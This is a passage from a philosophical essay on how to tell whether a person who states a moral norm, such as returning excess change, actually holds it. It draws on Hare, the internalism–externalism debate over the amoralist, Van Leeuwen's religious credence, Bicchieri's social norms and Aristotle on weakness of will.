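In *The Language of Morals* (1952), Hare argued that moral words are mainly used to guide choices. On his view, someone who sincerely agrees that she ought to do something also agrees to the command "Let me do it". He knew people don't always use the words this way. A man may say "You ought to go and call on the So-and-sos" and mean only that people of a certain sort expect a call. The man uses "ought" as if it stood in inverted commas, alluding to other people's judgements without making one himself.

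Hare distinguished three things that "I ought to do X" can mean. It can state a fact about society, that the generally accepted standard calls for X. It can state a fact about the speaker's psychology, that she feels she ought to do X. Or it can express her own judgement that she ought to do X. He thought that one utterance might combine these, though *Logic Fact and representation* criticizes him for never explaining how. The second meaning is easy to overlook. For example, Anna's upbringing may have left her with a twinge whenever she pockets a coin, and when she says she ought not to do it, she might be reporting the twinge without endorsing it.

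People can also go from judging by a standard to merely reporting it. Hare described how someone with very settled standards may increasingly treat them as plain description, until the standard is "ossified" and the word "ought" no longer guides her. *Logic Fact and representation* questions whether settled standards alone would make a person lose the desire behind them. That doubt seems fair, but a person could lose the desire for other reasons. Anna may have held the norm at twelve and stopped caring about it by thirty, while still reciting the same sentence.

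The obvious objection to Hare is that people often admit they ought to do something and don't even try. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, Hare first replied that such people are either psychologically unable to act or using "ought" in a weakened sense. He later accepted that different things go wrong in different cases. He admitted that he could not "prove or even render plausible" that everyone who says "ought" without accepting the command is using the word in an inverted-commas sense, so he proposed to make this true by definition.

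### The amoralist

The problem belongs to a wider dispute about moral judgement and motivation. In *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, Bromwich asks us to imagine a friend who can't decide whether to vote. Just before the polls close, you convince him that he morally ought to. He thanks you and goes home to bed, explaining that he doesn't see why this should give him any motive to vote. Most people would find this baffling. Motivational internalism explains their reaction by holding that a genuine moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation to act on it, at least in a rational person. Externalists deny that the link is necessary. They agree that moral judgements usually motivate people, but attribute this to something else about us, such as sympathy or a wish to be decent.

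Internalists can accept that other desires sometimes outweigh the motivation to act on a moral judgement. Lenman (1999), in *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, defends only a weak version of internalism, on which a person who makes a moral judgement has some desire that favours acting on it but may have stronger desires against doing so. Most internalists also make allowances for depression and weakness of will.

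The amoralist is the externalists' main counterexample to internalism. She calls acts wrong but doesn't care, though she is neither ill nor confused. David Brink made the best-known case for her in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989). He argued that we can imagine someone who regards certain demands as real moral demands, not just conventional ones, and is still unmoved. If we can imagine her without contradiction, she is possible. Internalism implies that she isn't, so internalism is false. Brink also thought that such people exist.

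Bromwich retells a more detailed example from Sigrún Svavarsdóttir. Patrick could help a politically persecuted stranger with almost no sacrifice. He readily agrees he has a moral obligation to do it, says he can't be bothered, and later shows no regret.

Lenman warns that it is easy to mistake partial indifference to morality for the amoralist's complete indifference. Someone who thinks swearing is wrong may try to stop, but may also urge others not to swear, raise their children not to, or vote for a party that opposes it. An amoralist would do none of these things. If Anna keeps the money but teaches her son to give it back, she is not an amoralist, however selfish she is at the till.

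Internalists usually answer Brink with Hare's reply that the amoralist only reports what other people call wrong. A criminal might do this when he tells the judge in a remorseful voice, hoping for a lighter sentence, that he knows what he did was "wrong". Brink complained that this reply doesn't take the amoralist seriously. Lenman answers that we can explain the real people who seem to be amoralists without supposing that they make genuine moral judgements. He says that anyone who still insists the amoralist is conceivable is assuming that externalism is true.

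Lenman points out that even a mere reporter can have unusual opinions about what morality requires, because she may think she understands her neighbours' code better than they do. An atheist may likewise think he interprets Scripture better than believers do, and he may be right.

Michael Smith gives a different reply in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He compares the amoralist to someone blind from birth who uses colour words reliably with the help of a machine that lets her feel how surfaces reflect light. She calls tomatoes red because of the same properties that lead sighted people to do so, not to report what they say, and she may even make fewer mistakes. Yet many philosophers deny that she has fully mastered the word "red", because she can't have the associated visual experience. Smith thinks motivation plays a similar part in moral judgement. On his view, the best we can say of amoralists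 is that "they try to make moral judgements but fail".

Smith's comparison shows that using a word correctly may not be enough for understanding it, and Bromwich supports the point with an example from Tyler Burge. A man Bromwich calls Albert picks out sofas as well as anyone but has become convinced that they are works of art or religious objects, and that most would collapse if anybody sat on them. He applies the word correctly without understanding what a sofa is. Patrick, unlike Albert, need not believe anything absurd about obligations. Bromwich accepts this difference and uses Albert only to show that correct use doesn't guarantee understanding, which leaves open whether Patrick understands what he says.

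Another of Lenman's arguments against the amoralist also applies to beliefs about norms. If everyone meant by "good" only what other people consider good, each person's meaning would depend on what others meant, and so on without end, and the word would have no content. So people can report what others consider good only if some people judge things to be good themselves. Lenman illustrates this with a planet called Amorality, where university departments record the moral facts and the results never affect anyone's behaviour. He finds the story preposterous and thinks an externalist can't easily explain why it is.

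Everybody in a town can state a norm, and expect the others to follow it, without anybody there holding it. Everyone in Anna's town might privately think it fine to keep extra change and wrongly assume that all the others disapprove, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Each person's belief that the others hold the norm would be false but intelligible. This is consistent with the regress, which shows only that not everybody can *mean* just "people hold that one ought".

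### Is the reply circular?

Internalists seem able to reclassify any counterexample. If someone says that an act is wrong but doesn't care, internalists can conclude that she must have been speaking in inverted commas. If the only evidence for this is that she doesn't care, no possible person could count against internalism, and Hare's definition doesn't solve this problem.

The same difficulty arises with real patients. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), Adina Roskies called people with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain, a "walking counterexample" to internalism. They reason normally about moral questions but often fail to act on their answers. They also lack the usual change in skin conductance when they see emotionally charged material, which Roskies takes as evidence that they have no motivation. Kennett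 and Fine raised three replies: the patients lack moral concepts, they speak in inverted commas, or they are motivated after all. Unless each reply comes with further predictions about what the patients will do, almost any finding about them would be compatible with internalism.

Bromwich thinks that internalists can avoid the circle by appealing to other views they hold. Many of them think that moral judgements are desire-like attitudes rather than beliefs. This view would explain why an indifferent person hasn't made a moral judgement, and it doesn't follow from internalism. But a standard argument for the view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, has as its premises internalism and the claim that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone. Internalists who accept the view because of this argument are still reasoning in a circle.

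Svavarsdóttir argued that if a theory excludes a reasonable explanation of what someone does, its defenders bear the burden of proof. Externalists can allow that a particular person like Patrick is secretly motivated, or that he isn't sincere. Internalists have to rule out in advance that he is sincere, understands what he is saying and has no motivation, all at once. Bromwich replies with Patrick's twin sister Patricia, who agrees that she ought to help and then helps. In her case, Bromwich says, the externalist excludes an explanation, namely that her judgement necessarily motivated her. Svavarsdóttir has the better argument here, because the two cases don't seem parallel. An externalist can accept any account of what went on in Patricia's mind and deny only that it had to happen that way, whereas an internalist denies that sincerity, understanding and a complete lack of motivation could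 ever occur together in Patrick's.

So the charge of circularity has some force when internalists use inverted commas to protect their theory, but that doesn't mean we can never have good grounds for saying that a particular person believes only that society requires something. If a man misses a meeting and I say that he must be ill, my explanation is empty as long as his absence is my only evidence, but taking his temperature would give me other evidence. Similarly, a belief about what the neighbours think should respond to news about the neighbours, and we can check whether Anna's does without first deciding whether she is motivated.

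This approach can also give an answer that internalists won't like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who judges that she morally ought to work to help the sick and poor. After 20 years of doing so, she decides she has done enough and is no longer moved to help, though she isn't depressed and hasn't changed her judgement. A survey showing that most people expect no such sacrifice would presumably not change her judgement either. So she isn't reporting convention, even though she is as unmoved as Patrick. Some internalists accept cases like hers and claim only that a moral judgement must be suitably connected to other judgements that did motivate, such as her own earlier ones.

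### Four probes

The simplest test for Anna is to see what she does when no one is watching. If she believes only that society requires her to return the money, and she returns it to keep people's good opinion, she should keep it whenever they can't find out. Her record at the till fits this, but it fits just as well if she holds the norm and is steadily tempted to break it. We would learn more if she regularly returned money that no one could trace to her. To maintain that she believes only that society requires it, we would then need some extra motive, such as habit or a superstitious feeling that someone always finds out.

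Next, suppose **the convention changes**. A scandal makes the supermarket chain so unpopular that everybody in town comes to think it fair to keep its overpayments. If Anna was only reporting the town's view, she should now say that there is no need to give the money back. She wouldn't need an argument, because the fact she was reporting has changed. If she holds the norm, we should expect her to say something like "They all think it's fine now, but it isn't." She might also change her mind, but then she should have some reason besides other people having changed theirs.

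We can test this without waiting for a scandal by asking Anna whether it would be all right to keep the money if everyone thought so. Psychologists ask children similar questions about rules and authority. An adult's answer is less informative than it seems, because society expects people to hold this norm as their own and not merely comply with it. Someone who knows what society requires will therefore know that "it would still be wrong" is the respectable answer. The way a person argues is harder to fake. If a visitor from abroad tells Anna that people may keep such money, and she meant only that people here think otherwise, they have nothing to disagree about, since each may be right about their own country. Hare made a related objection to the theory that moral judgements only report the speaker's own attitudes, which he thought would make moral disagreement impossible. If Anna tries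 to convince the visitor that he is mistaken, she is treating the norm as more than a local custom.

The third probe is her reaction when **someone else breaks the norm and only she knows**. Suppose that, in a shop she doesn't normally use, she sees a stranger pocket a banknote the cashier gave him by mistake. If she believes only that society requires people to return such money, she may note that people would disapprove, or wonder whether he will get away with it, but she has no reason to think worse of him. If she holds the norm, she should think at least a little worse of him, even if she is too shy to say so. This probe has an advantage over watching her at the till, because she gives up nothing by silently disapproving of a stranger. Temptation can explain why she keeps extra change herself, but not why she doesn't mind when he does. Neither the shop nor the money should be hers, because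 otherwise she might only be annoyed at her own loss or envious of his luck. It is difficult to find out what she thinks, since once she tells us, she has an audience again.

Finally, Anna's feelings when **she breaks the norm herself** are evidence of whether she holds it. Guilt and fear of exposure can both keep a person awake, but different news relieves them. Suppose Anna learns that the shop's camera was broken and the cashier has moved to another city. If she was only afraid, this should end her worry. If she feels guilty, it shouldn't help much, and she may feel worse because she can no longer put things right quietly. Now suppose she learns instead that the cashier had to make up the missing ten euros out of her own wages, and that nobody suspects Anna. Her fear should stay the same, but any guilt should grow. What she does about the feeling is also evidence. Posting the money back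 anonymously relieves guilt, but for someone who is only worried about being caught, it is a needless expense and a small extra risk.

Even guilt doesn't prove that Anna holds the norm, since Hare's second meaning allowed for people who have the feeling without endorsing it. Someone who has left a strict religion may feel guilty about working on the Sabbath for years after she has stopped thinking it is wrong. But she can usually tell us that the feeling is a leftover, and she doesn't think worse of other people who work that day. If Anna feels guilty about the money, disapproves of the stranger and still says he was wrong after the town's opinion changes, it would be perverse to say that she is only reporting what society requires.

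### When the judgement changes

Smith's further argument for internalism suggests another way to tell the two beliefs apart. Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, explains it with a man who has always voted for the libertarian party until a friend persuades him that it is right to vote for the social democrats instead. If he is a good and strong-willed person, we expect him to want to vote for the social democrats from then on. His motivation reliably changes when his judgement does. Smith thinks internalism explains this, because it holds that someone who judges it right to do something either has some motivation to do it or is being irrational.

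The voter's old desire was to vote libertarian, so it can't explain his new one. The externalist could suggest that the voter also had a standing desire to do whatever is right, and formed the new desire because he now thinks that voting for the social democrats is right. Smith objects that this turns a good man into someone with a "fetish" about rightness. A good husband saves his wife because he cares about her. If he saves her only because he wants to do the right thing and saving one's wife is right, he has the wrong sort of motive.

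Lillehammer replies that the husband in Smith's example doesn't change his mind about anything, so the example tells us little about people who do. He also thinks there is often nothing wrong with wanting to do the right thing as such. For example, a woman who is tired of her husband meets a charming man at a party. For the moment she doesn't care about her husband's feelings, but she still judges that they make an affair wrong, and her general wish to do right keeps her from having one. Similarly, a father may report his murderer son to the police because it is right, knowing that his son will face execution. It would be strange to demand that he also want, for its own sake, to send his son to his death.

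The externalist can add that good people have both kinds of motive. *Externalism, motivation, and moral knowledge* gives the example of someone who wants to do what is right and also cares directly about justice. For Svavarsdóttir, the general wish to do right has a more modest role. It helps a person get from judging that she should do something to wanting to do it, and the new desire can then persist without it. These replies seem sufficient, because they explain why motivation follows judgement in good people and allow for people in whom it doesn't. Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, still defends the link between judgement and motivation, with the qualification "ceteris paribus", or other things being equal. In a retrospective on the book, Smith remains convinced that the solution to the problem he posed is a form of moral rationalism, roughly the view that moral requirements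 are requirements of reason.

Both sides accept that motivation usually follows judgement, so we can ask what changes Anna's judgement. Someone might tell her that shops often take missing money out of the cashier's pay. That is a reason to think people ought to return the money, but it isn't evidence that people here think so. Someone else might show her a poll in which most of her neighbours say they would keep it. The poll is evidence of what people here think, and at most indirect evidence of whether they are right. If the fact about wages makes her more insistent that the money should go back, and perhaps makes her return it now and then, she was probably thinking about the norm itself. If only the poll changes her judgement, she was probably thinking about what her neighbours believe.

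### What a belief is about and where it came from

But the poll could make a difference for other reasons, and this is where it is easiest to make a mistake. Three people might each say they return extra change "because that's what society says", even though only one of them has the weaker belief.

One person believes only that society requires people to return the money. Another believes that people ought to return it, and believes this because society told her so. Her belief came from society, but it is about what people ought to do. We learn most of what we know from other people, and Price's belief that Rome was founded in 753 BC wasn't about his schoolbooks, although he may well have got it from one. If Anna's grandmother taught her to return the money, and Anna took her word for it, she holds the norm as much as someone who worked it out alone. She may hold it less securely, because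 if she finds out that her grandmother had doubts, she may start to have some too. But she will then doubt whether people ought to return the money, not just whether her grandmother was a good guide.

The last person thinks that people ought to return the money only because returning it is the convention. Societies could manage perfectly well with a rule that customers and shops each bear the cost of their own mistakes. But this town has the other rule, people rely on it, and so she thinks that one ought to follow it. Driving on the left is like this. Hardly anyone thinks that the left is better in itself, yet a British driver who believes she ought to keep left isn't merely reporting British opinion. Her reasoning has two premises:

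1. People ought to follow the local rule when others rely on it.
2. The local rule is to keep left.

Together they imply that she ought to keep left. Someone with only a belief about the norm has the second premise without the first, so by Hare's rule he can't derive an "ought" of his own. If the visitor to the mosque thinks that guests ought to respect their hosts' rules, he holds the norm about shoes while he is there, though he would drop it if the congregation did. If he only wants to avoid a scene, he doesn't hold it. We could tell which is true by seeing whether he keeps his shoes off when he is alone in the building.

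So a change in the convention is not enough to identify the weaker belief. When the town turns against the supermarket and starts keeping its money, all three people may stop saying that one ought to give it back, but they should differ in what they say about last year. The first will say that people used to think keeping the money was wrong. The second, who trusted society's judgement, will say that she used to think it was wrong but may have been mistaken. The third will say that it *was* wrong last year, because people relied on the rule then, but isn't wrong now. The third may still feel bad about a banknote she kept last spring, while the first has no reason to.

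### Students who ought to give to famine relief

Suppose a philosophy class reads Peter Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972). Singer argues that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance, we ought to do it. We would ruin our clothes to pull a drowning child out of a pond, and he thinks a starving child's distance from us makes no moral difference. Most of the students can't find a mistake in the argument. They conclude that they must give much of their spare money to famine relief, and they say so in their essays. By the end of the term, hardly any of them have given anything.

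Society doesn't require these students to give to famine relief. Singer knew that he was arguing against the ordinary view, on which such a gift is generous and nobody does wrong by buying a new coat instead. So a student who says "I must give" can't just be reporting what people generally think. She didn't get the idea from society either, except perhaps from her lecturer.

Hare's analysis can still apply to the student in two ways. First, the relevant group may be her seminar rather than society at large, so that "I ought to give" means something like "that's what you have to say in this course". If so, we would expect her to stop saying it after the exam, or when she takes a course in which everyone thinks Singer is wrong. Second, she may be like Lenman's atheist, working out what her neighbours' code would require if they applied it consistently. They all say that one must save the child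 in the pond, and she thinks that by their own standard they should be sending money abroad. She could reach that conclusion without accepting their code herself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar difference between people who believe they have a duty to contribute. Some write a cheque to Oxfam, while others feel no inclination to. One side in the debate takes this to show that belief alone doesn't motivate anyone. The other replies that the people who don't give may have other beliefs or stronger competing motives. A student who wants to keep her money has such a motive, so we learn little about which kind of person she is from her not giving. We would learn more from her private opinion of a classmate who spends his savings on a motorbike, or from how she feels a year from now when she throws away a charity's envelope. If she feels that she has let someone down,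 she probably holds the norm.

Some students may feel nothing about the envelope or the motorbike, yet defend Singer's conclusion for years to friends who think it absurd, with nothing to gain by it. An externalist would say that they hold the norm and are unmoved by it, while Smith would say that they have tried to make a moral judgement and failed. But neither could plausibly say that these students believe only that society requires them to give, because everyone around them rejects the conclusion.

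## Stated norms that rest on attitudes other than belief

If Anna believes only that society requires people to return money that isn't theirs, she has an ordinary belief with a weaker content. We could instead keep the original content, that people ought to return the money, and say that her attitude to it is something other than belief. Neil Van Leeuwen, a philosopher who studies religious conviction, illustrates the difference between attitude and content with an example. Bob believes that coffee is acidic, Jennifer hypothesises that it is acidic, and Sam believes that it is alkaline. Bob and Jennifer have different attitudes to the same content, while Bob and Sam have the same attitude to different contents. An attitude is the way a thought functions in someone's mind. We can't tell from the sentence "people ought to return it" how the thought functions in Anna's mind.

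### Belief in belief

Carl Sagan told a story about a man who claims to have a dragon in his garage. When visitors ask to see it, he says it is invisible. When they offer to listen for its breathing, he says it is inaudible, and when they suggest throwing flour into the air to show its outline, he says flour passes through it. Sagan used the story to make a point about untestable hypotheses, but Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Belief in Belief* that the man must expect to find an ordinary garage, because he knows in advance which results he will have to explain away.

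Yudkowsky explains the man's behaviour with Daniel Dennett's idea of "belief in belief". When something is hard to believe, it is often much easier to believe that one ought to believe it. A child who has started to doubt that Santa Claus exists may still think he is supposed to believe, and so try to push the doubts away. Strictly speaking, this is an ordinary belief about a belief, but the person does not expect to meet the dragon or Santa Claus he professes to believe in.

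Yudkowsky thinks Dennett's version is too simple. Hardly anyone can admit to himself "I don't believe this, but I ought to", because by his own standards he would be admitting a fault. So belief in belief usually shows in what a person avoids. The man with the dragon may flinch from the prospect of public ridicule, or of no longer being the person who discovered a dragon, without ever thinking that believing in it is good for him.

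Norms are harder to test in this way. A dragon would make a difference to the garage, but the claim that people ought to return extra change implies nothing about what Anna will find in her purse. Asking whether she sets off for the shop expecting to hand back any extra money may not settle the matter either, because someone who holds the norm and knows her own weaknesses may also expect to keep it.

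Another difficulty is explaining why Anna would think it good to believe that people ought to return the money. The obvious reason is that people who believe this return more money. But if that is her reason, she already thinks it good for the money to be returned, which is close to holding the norm. Belief in belief is clearly a separate state only if she values the conviction for some other reason, such as the sort of person it makes her. Belief in belief can also concern other people's beliefs. A shop owner who cheats his suppliers without guilt may be glad that his cashiers think cheating is wrong.

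### Convictions that mark a group

Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, argues that the word "belief" covers at least two attitudes. One is factual belief, which guides what a person does in every setting where its content is relevant. Someone who believes that Napoleon was French would use that belief even when ordering a pizza, if the shop offered a discount for answering a question about Napoleon. Imagining guides a person only during the pretence, so a man who had been pretending to be Napoleon would not answer the shop's question as though he were Napoleon.

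We keep our factual beliefs even while we pretend. In an experiment Van Leeuwen describes, adults held a pretend picnic with children and then took a real bite out of a Playdough "cookie". The children were surprised, so they must have still known it was Playdough while they were pretending.

Van Leeuwen calls the other attitude religious credence, and thinks it resembles imagining more than factual belief in several ways. He cites research on the Vezo of Madagascar, who treat their dead ancestors as powerful when building tombs or interpreting dreams, but treat death as the end of a person in other contexts. On his account, people act on credences mainly in certain settings and usually keep them despite contrary evidence. Credences also help to show who belongs to a group, which a claim with compelling evidence could not do because outsiders would accept it too. Their content need not be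 religious. Van Leeuwen (2026) suggests that political camps have turned claims about climate change into marks of identity in much the same way.

A ban on pork would serve this purpose well because it can distinguish one group from another, whereas "Don't murder" can't, since nearly everyone affirms it. Suppose Anna belongs to a food cooperative whose members pride themselves on being more honest than other people. At meetings she sincerely says that people must give back what isn't theirs. She returns extra change at the cooperative's till, but it doesn't occur to her that the same rule might apply at the supermarket.

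Only part of Van Leeuwen's contrast applies to norms. A factual belief that something is in the cupboard disappears when we look and find the cupboard empty. No such observation would show Anna that people needn't return the money, even if she holds the norm wholeheartedly, so we learn little about her attitude from its resistance to evidence. We learn more by asking in which settings the norm guides her.

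Schwitzgebel reviewed Van Leeuwen's later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He accepts that some people have attitudes like this, but says Van Leeuwen has no systematic evidence about how many. He suggests that people who pray for healing and also see a doctor may simply be 75 per cent confident that prayer works. He also suspects that many attitudes fall between the two types.

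Schwitzgebel's most interesting objection starts from the fact that people can believe the Earth is billions of years old while imagining that it is young, and feel no conflict. But he expects most people who say they believe in a young Earth to insist that the scientists are wrong. If they feel they have to choose between the two claims, they seem to have the same kind of attitude to both. Similarly, if it bothers Anna, when she is alone, that she says one thing at meetings and does another at the supermarket, she is treating the norm as one that applies in both places.

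### "I think" and "I believe"

Ordinary people seem to recognise a distinction like Van Leeuwen's when they describe others. Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, report three experiments with 1,843 American adults in total. In the first, 383 people each read one of eight short stories. In two of the stories, Adam hears a rumour that his old friend John stole money from a charity. In one, he doubts the rumour because it doesn't fit what he knows about John, and he would accept strong evidence. In the other, he doubts it because he wants to be a loyal friend, and he would have trouble accepting John's guilt whatever the evidence. In both, he believes that John did not steal the money.

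Participants then chose the more natural way to describe Adam's state of mind. When the character's reason was loyalty, faith or something similar, the odds of choosing "believes" over "thinks" were about 2.4 times as high, and the odds of choosing "decided to believe" over "decided whether to believe" were about 2.7 times as high. The odds of rejecting a description in terms of probability were about 1.7 times as high. Participants didn't rate the characters as significantly more certain in one version than in the other, so differences in confidence don't explain these results.

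The second experiment, with about 720 people, tested the reverse inference. Alex and Blaine agree, for example, that there is alien life on Earth, but Alex says "I believe" and Blaine says "I think". Participants judged Blaine more likely to change his mind if he saw contrary evidence, with an average of about 1.5 on a scale from −3 (definitely Alex) to 3 (definitely Blaine). They also judged Blaine more interested in having accurate beliefs, but the average was only about 0.4. The other two contrasts in wording gave similar results.

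This experiment is weaker evidence than the first, because participants also thought that Alex was more certain, and people who are certain are harder to persuade. Vesga and colleagues say that the results hold when they control for certainty. But they appear to have done this by averaging a statistical model's predictions for the same participants. In an ordinary linear model, that average equals the average of the original answers, so this check wouldn't remove the effect of certainty.

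In the third study, 740 people guessed which of the two speakers had done something. In some versions, one speaker had anonymously given $1,000 to scientists studying how to combat threats from aliens, which is a waste of money if aliens don't exist. In others, one had become a spokesperson for alien enthusiasts, which shows loyalty to that group whether or not aliens exist. Participants leaned more toward the "I think" speaker for the donation than for the public role, by 0.6 to 0.9 points on the seven-point scale across the three contrasts in wording. But on average they thought the "I believe" speaker was more likely to have done either, perhaps because he seemed more certain.

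So people seem to distinguish between ways of believing the same thing. This is only indirect evidence that minds contain two kinds of belief, as Vesga and colleagues acknowledge. None of the five claims in the last two experiments was a norm. Someone who says "I *believe* people should return money" may be telling us about her loyalties, but we would need a separate experiment to find out whether listeners take it that way.

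### How common are these states?

Philosophers have proposed several states that people mistake for beliefs, which Levy (2024) calls "shmeliefs" in *Believing in Shmeliefs*. In his own version, a person starts by playing with an idea, such as a conspiracy theory in which her side are the heroes, and becomes so absorbed that she forgets she is playing. He thinks this happens, but less often than Van Leeuwen and others suggest.

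Many odd statements are insincere. In a study that Levy describes, researchers showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. Of those who said they had voted for Trump, 15 per cent chose the photograph of his inauguration, although that crowd was plainly smaller. Levy thinks they were expressing support for their side. Other people answer surveys as a joke, or make up an opinion on the spot because someone asked for one.

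Levy's other reason is that a real belief may guide very little of what a person does because its content is vague or difficult. Someone who believes in evolution may not notice that a claim about viruses conflicts with it. Van Leeuwen had accused theorists, in *The Factual Belief Fallacy*, of overlooking the many mundane beliefs people have. Levy thinks it is also a mistake to expect every genuine belief to work like a mundane one.

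Van Leeuwen and Levy disagree about how to explain some experiments that concern norms directly. Christians bid more in charity auctions on Sundays than on other days, Hindus played economic games more generously near a temple, and Muslims gave more to charity just after the call to prayer. Van Leeuwen takes such findings as evidence of an attitude that operates only in religious settings. Levy thinks the setting reminds people of something they believe all week. We could test this by neutrally reminding people of the norm on a Tuesday. If they then give as much as they do on Sunday, they probably believed in the norm all along and just hadn't been thinking about it.

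Levy allows that a sincere and fairly stable conviction may be a shmelief if the person didn't form it merely in response to the question, and it still fails to guide her when its implications are plain to her. His example is the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, according to which senior Democrats were abusing kidnapped children. Anyone who seriously believed this had an obvious reason to try to free them.

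Anna's norm is also plain, so we can't excuse her on the ground that it is hard to apply. (Daniel, the student who affirms equal respect for low-paid workers, has a better claim to this excuse, because it is often unclear what equal respect requires.) But it doesn't follow that her conviction is a shmelief. Someone who believed in Pizzagate would presumably want the children to be free, so it is puzzling if he does nothing, whereas Anna's keeping the ten euros isn't puzzling, because she wants them.

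### Following a rule if others do

Anna's norm may instead rest on a preference. According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, people prefer to follow a social norm only on certain conditions. In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso identify two relevant expectations, an empirical one that other people will follow the rule and a normative one that other people think one ought to follow it. Someone at a bus stop may prefer to queue as long as the others are queuing and would think badly of her if she didn't. If they all start pushing, she will push too, even though her opinion of queues hasn't changed.

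A conditional preference is more than a belief about the norm. Two people may have the same information about what their neighbours do and expect, but only one may be willing to go along with it. This preference can also explain why someone doesn't do what she says people ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes Bicchieri's view that normative beliefs and behaviour agree only when a person has both the conditional preference and the belief that others will conform. Anna may think that hardly anyone returns extra change, and she may not want to be the only one who does.

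Whether she then holds the norm depends on what she thinks people ought to do. If she thinks they ought to return the money when others generally do, she holds a conditional norm and isn't breaking it. If she thinks they ought to return it whatever others do, she prefers to do less than she believes she ought to.

Her record at the till doesn't fit this explanation very well, though. A friend's presence doesn't affect how many people in town return extra change, or what they think she ought to do. If those expectations are enough to make her return it in company, they should be enough when she is alone. We would have to add that she cares what others expect only when they can show their disapproval.

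Bicchieri contrasts social norms with personal or moral norms, which people follow whatever they expect of others. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, doubt that unconditional norms are common enough to be of much interest to social scientists. If someone announced that it was morally wrong to sign documents in green ink, and nobody agreed, we would think she had misunderstood what morality is. They add that Bicchieri can't set moral norms aside, because people moralise many of the norms she most wants to explain, such as those about genital cutting.

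The second point seems right, but the green ink example shows only that a norm is hard to take seriously if no one else shares it and there is no apparent reason for it. It doesn't show that unconditional norms are rare. Most people share their norm against cruelty with nearly everybody they know, and many would still refuse to torture a prisoner if everyone around them started doing it. Whether a norm is unconditional depends on what the person would do if others stopped following it, not on how many people follow it now.

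### When everyone misjudges everyone else

People can also be wrong about what others expect. When a whole group makes the same mistake, it is called pluralistic ignorance, and the standard example is student drinking. In *Pluralistic ignorance and alcohol use on campus* (1993), Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported that students were, on average, less comfortable with drinking on their campus than they thought the average student was. Those estimates can't have been accurate, because if students' own comfort averages 5 out of 10, an average guess of 7 is too high.

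The usual interpretation is that the students publicly upheld a norm of relaxed drinking that they privately rejected. Ross and Wang think this conflates two different things. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for cases where people express support for a norm they dislike because they fear what others would do if they spoke up. He used it to explain why support for the communist regimes of Eastern Europe collapsed so quickly in the late 1980s. Once people saw how many others had been pretending, they stopped pretending themselves. Drinking on campus, by contrast, has declined only slowly, even as students' estimates of it have become somewhat more accurate.

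Ross and Wang offer a different account, in which some students enjoy drinking a lot, while more follow the crowd and regret it afterwards. Nobody has asked these students to work out whether people *ought* to drink like this, and there may be no fact of the matter about what they think. Their account is plausible, and Prentice and Miller's comparison doesn't rule it out, because a student can feel uncomfortable at a party without having any view about what other people should do there.

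If everyone in Anna's town is secretly happy to keep extra change, the town is the reverse of the campus, where students see each other drinking but can't see each other's discomfort. People in the town hear each other say that extra change should go back, but nobody sees what the others do when they are alone at the till. Kuran thought that people sometimes come to prefer what they have been professing, though, so a town that began by pretending could end up holding the norm.

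### What would tell them apart in Anna's case

Suppose the local newspaper publishes a reliable survey showing that nine in ten people return extra change even when nobody would notice, and think everyone should. If Anna has only been waiting for others to do their part, we should expect her to start returning it too, even when she is alone. If she privately rejects the norm and has been hiding this, the survey gives her a reason to hide it more carefully, but no reason to return money that nobody will miss. Now suppose the survey shows instead that most people keep the money and see nothing wrong with it. If she has been pretending, we should expect her to stop reciting the norm and probably to feel some relief.

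To find out whether her conviction is limited to the cooperative, we would have to compare what she does when alone at its till and when alone at the supermarket. If she returns the money only at the cooperative, the difference can't be due to an audience. A note on her shopping list saying "check the change" might then show whether she had just failed to think of the norm at the supermarket. If she reads the note, counts the extra coins, remembers what she said at the last meeting and still sees no connection between the coins and what she said, Van Leeuwen's account fits her better than Levy's. The note should be in her own handwriting, since one from the cooperative might put her back in the role of a member.

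Belief in belief is the hardest of these states to detect, because the survey and the change of shop may make no difference to it. Anna would be protecting her idea of herself as someone with this conviction, so we could show her the record of the twenty occasions. If she disputes the count, or has explanations ready for occasions nobody has mentioned yet, she is behaving somewhat like the man with the dragon. This is weak evidence, though, since people also make excuses for breaking norms they hold.

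Like Ross and Wang's drinkers, Anna may also have no view of her own about the money. She may say the sentence because she learned it as a child and it is what people say. In that case we can't simply ask her what she really thinks, because a question can produce an opinion that the person didn't have before, as Levy points out about surveys.

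## When someone breaks a norm they do hold

Anna may hold the norm and still keep the money. Philosophers call this weakness of will ("incontinence" in older translations from the Greek), which means acting against what one judges best at the time. It is the main alternative to the explanation that she doesn't hold the norm, and probably the one Anna would prefer. Anyone can claim weakness of will, so we need to know what else should be true of her if the claim is honest.

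### Aristotle's drunk

Socrates thought that weakness of will never happens, and that people who seem to act against what they judge best are ignorant of what is best. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle objects that this plainly contradicts what we observe, but he then concedes a good deal to Socrates in his own account.

Aristotle points out that we can know something without using the knowledge. To act on a rule, we also need to see that the case in front of us falls under it. If a man thinks everything sweet ought to be tasted, and sees that something is sweet, he tastes it at once unless something prevents him. The weak man has a rule against tasting. But he also thinks sweet things are pleasant, sees that this one is sweet, and has an appetite for it, so he eats it. He still has the rule, but he either doesn't think that it applies to the thing in his hand or doesn't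 use that thought.

A weak-willed man may say he shouldn't be eating something while he eats it. Aristotle thinks his words mean no more than an actor's lines and don't prove that he knows he shouldn't. Drunk men recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles, and beginners string together the phrases of a science they don't yet know.

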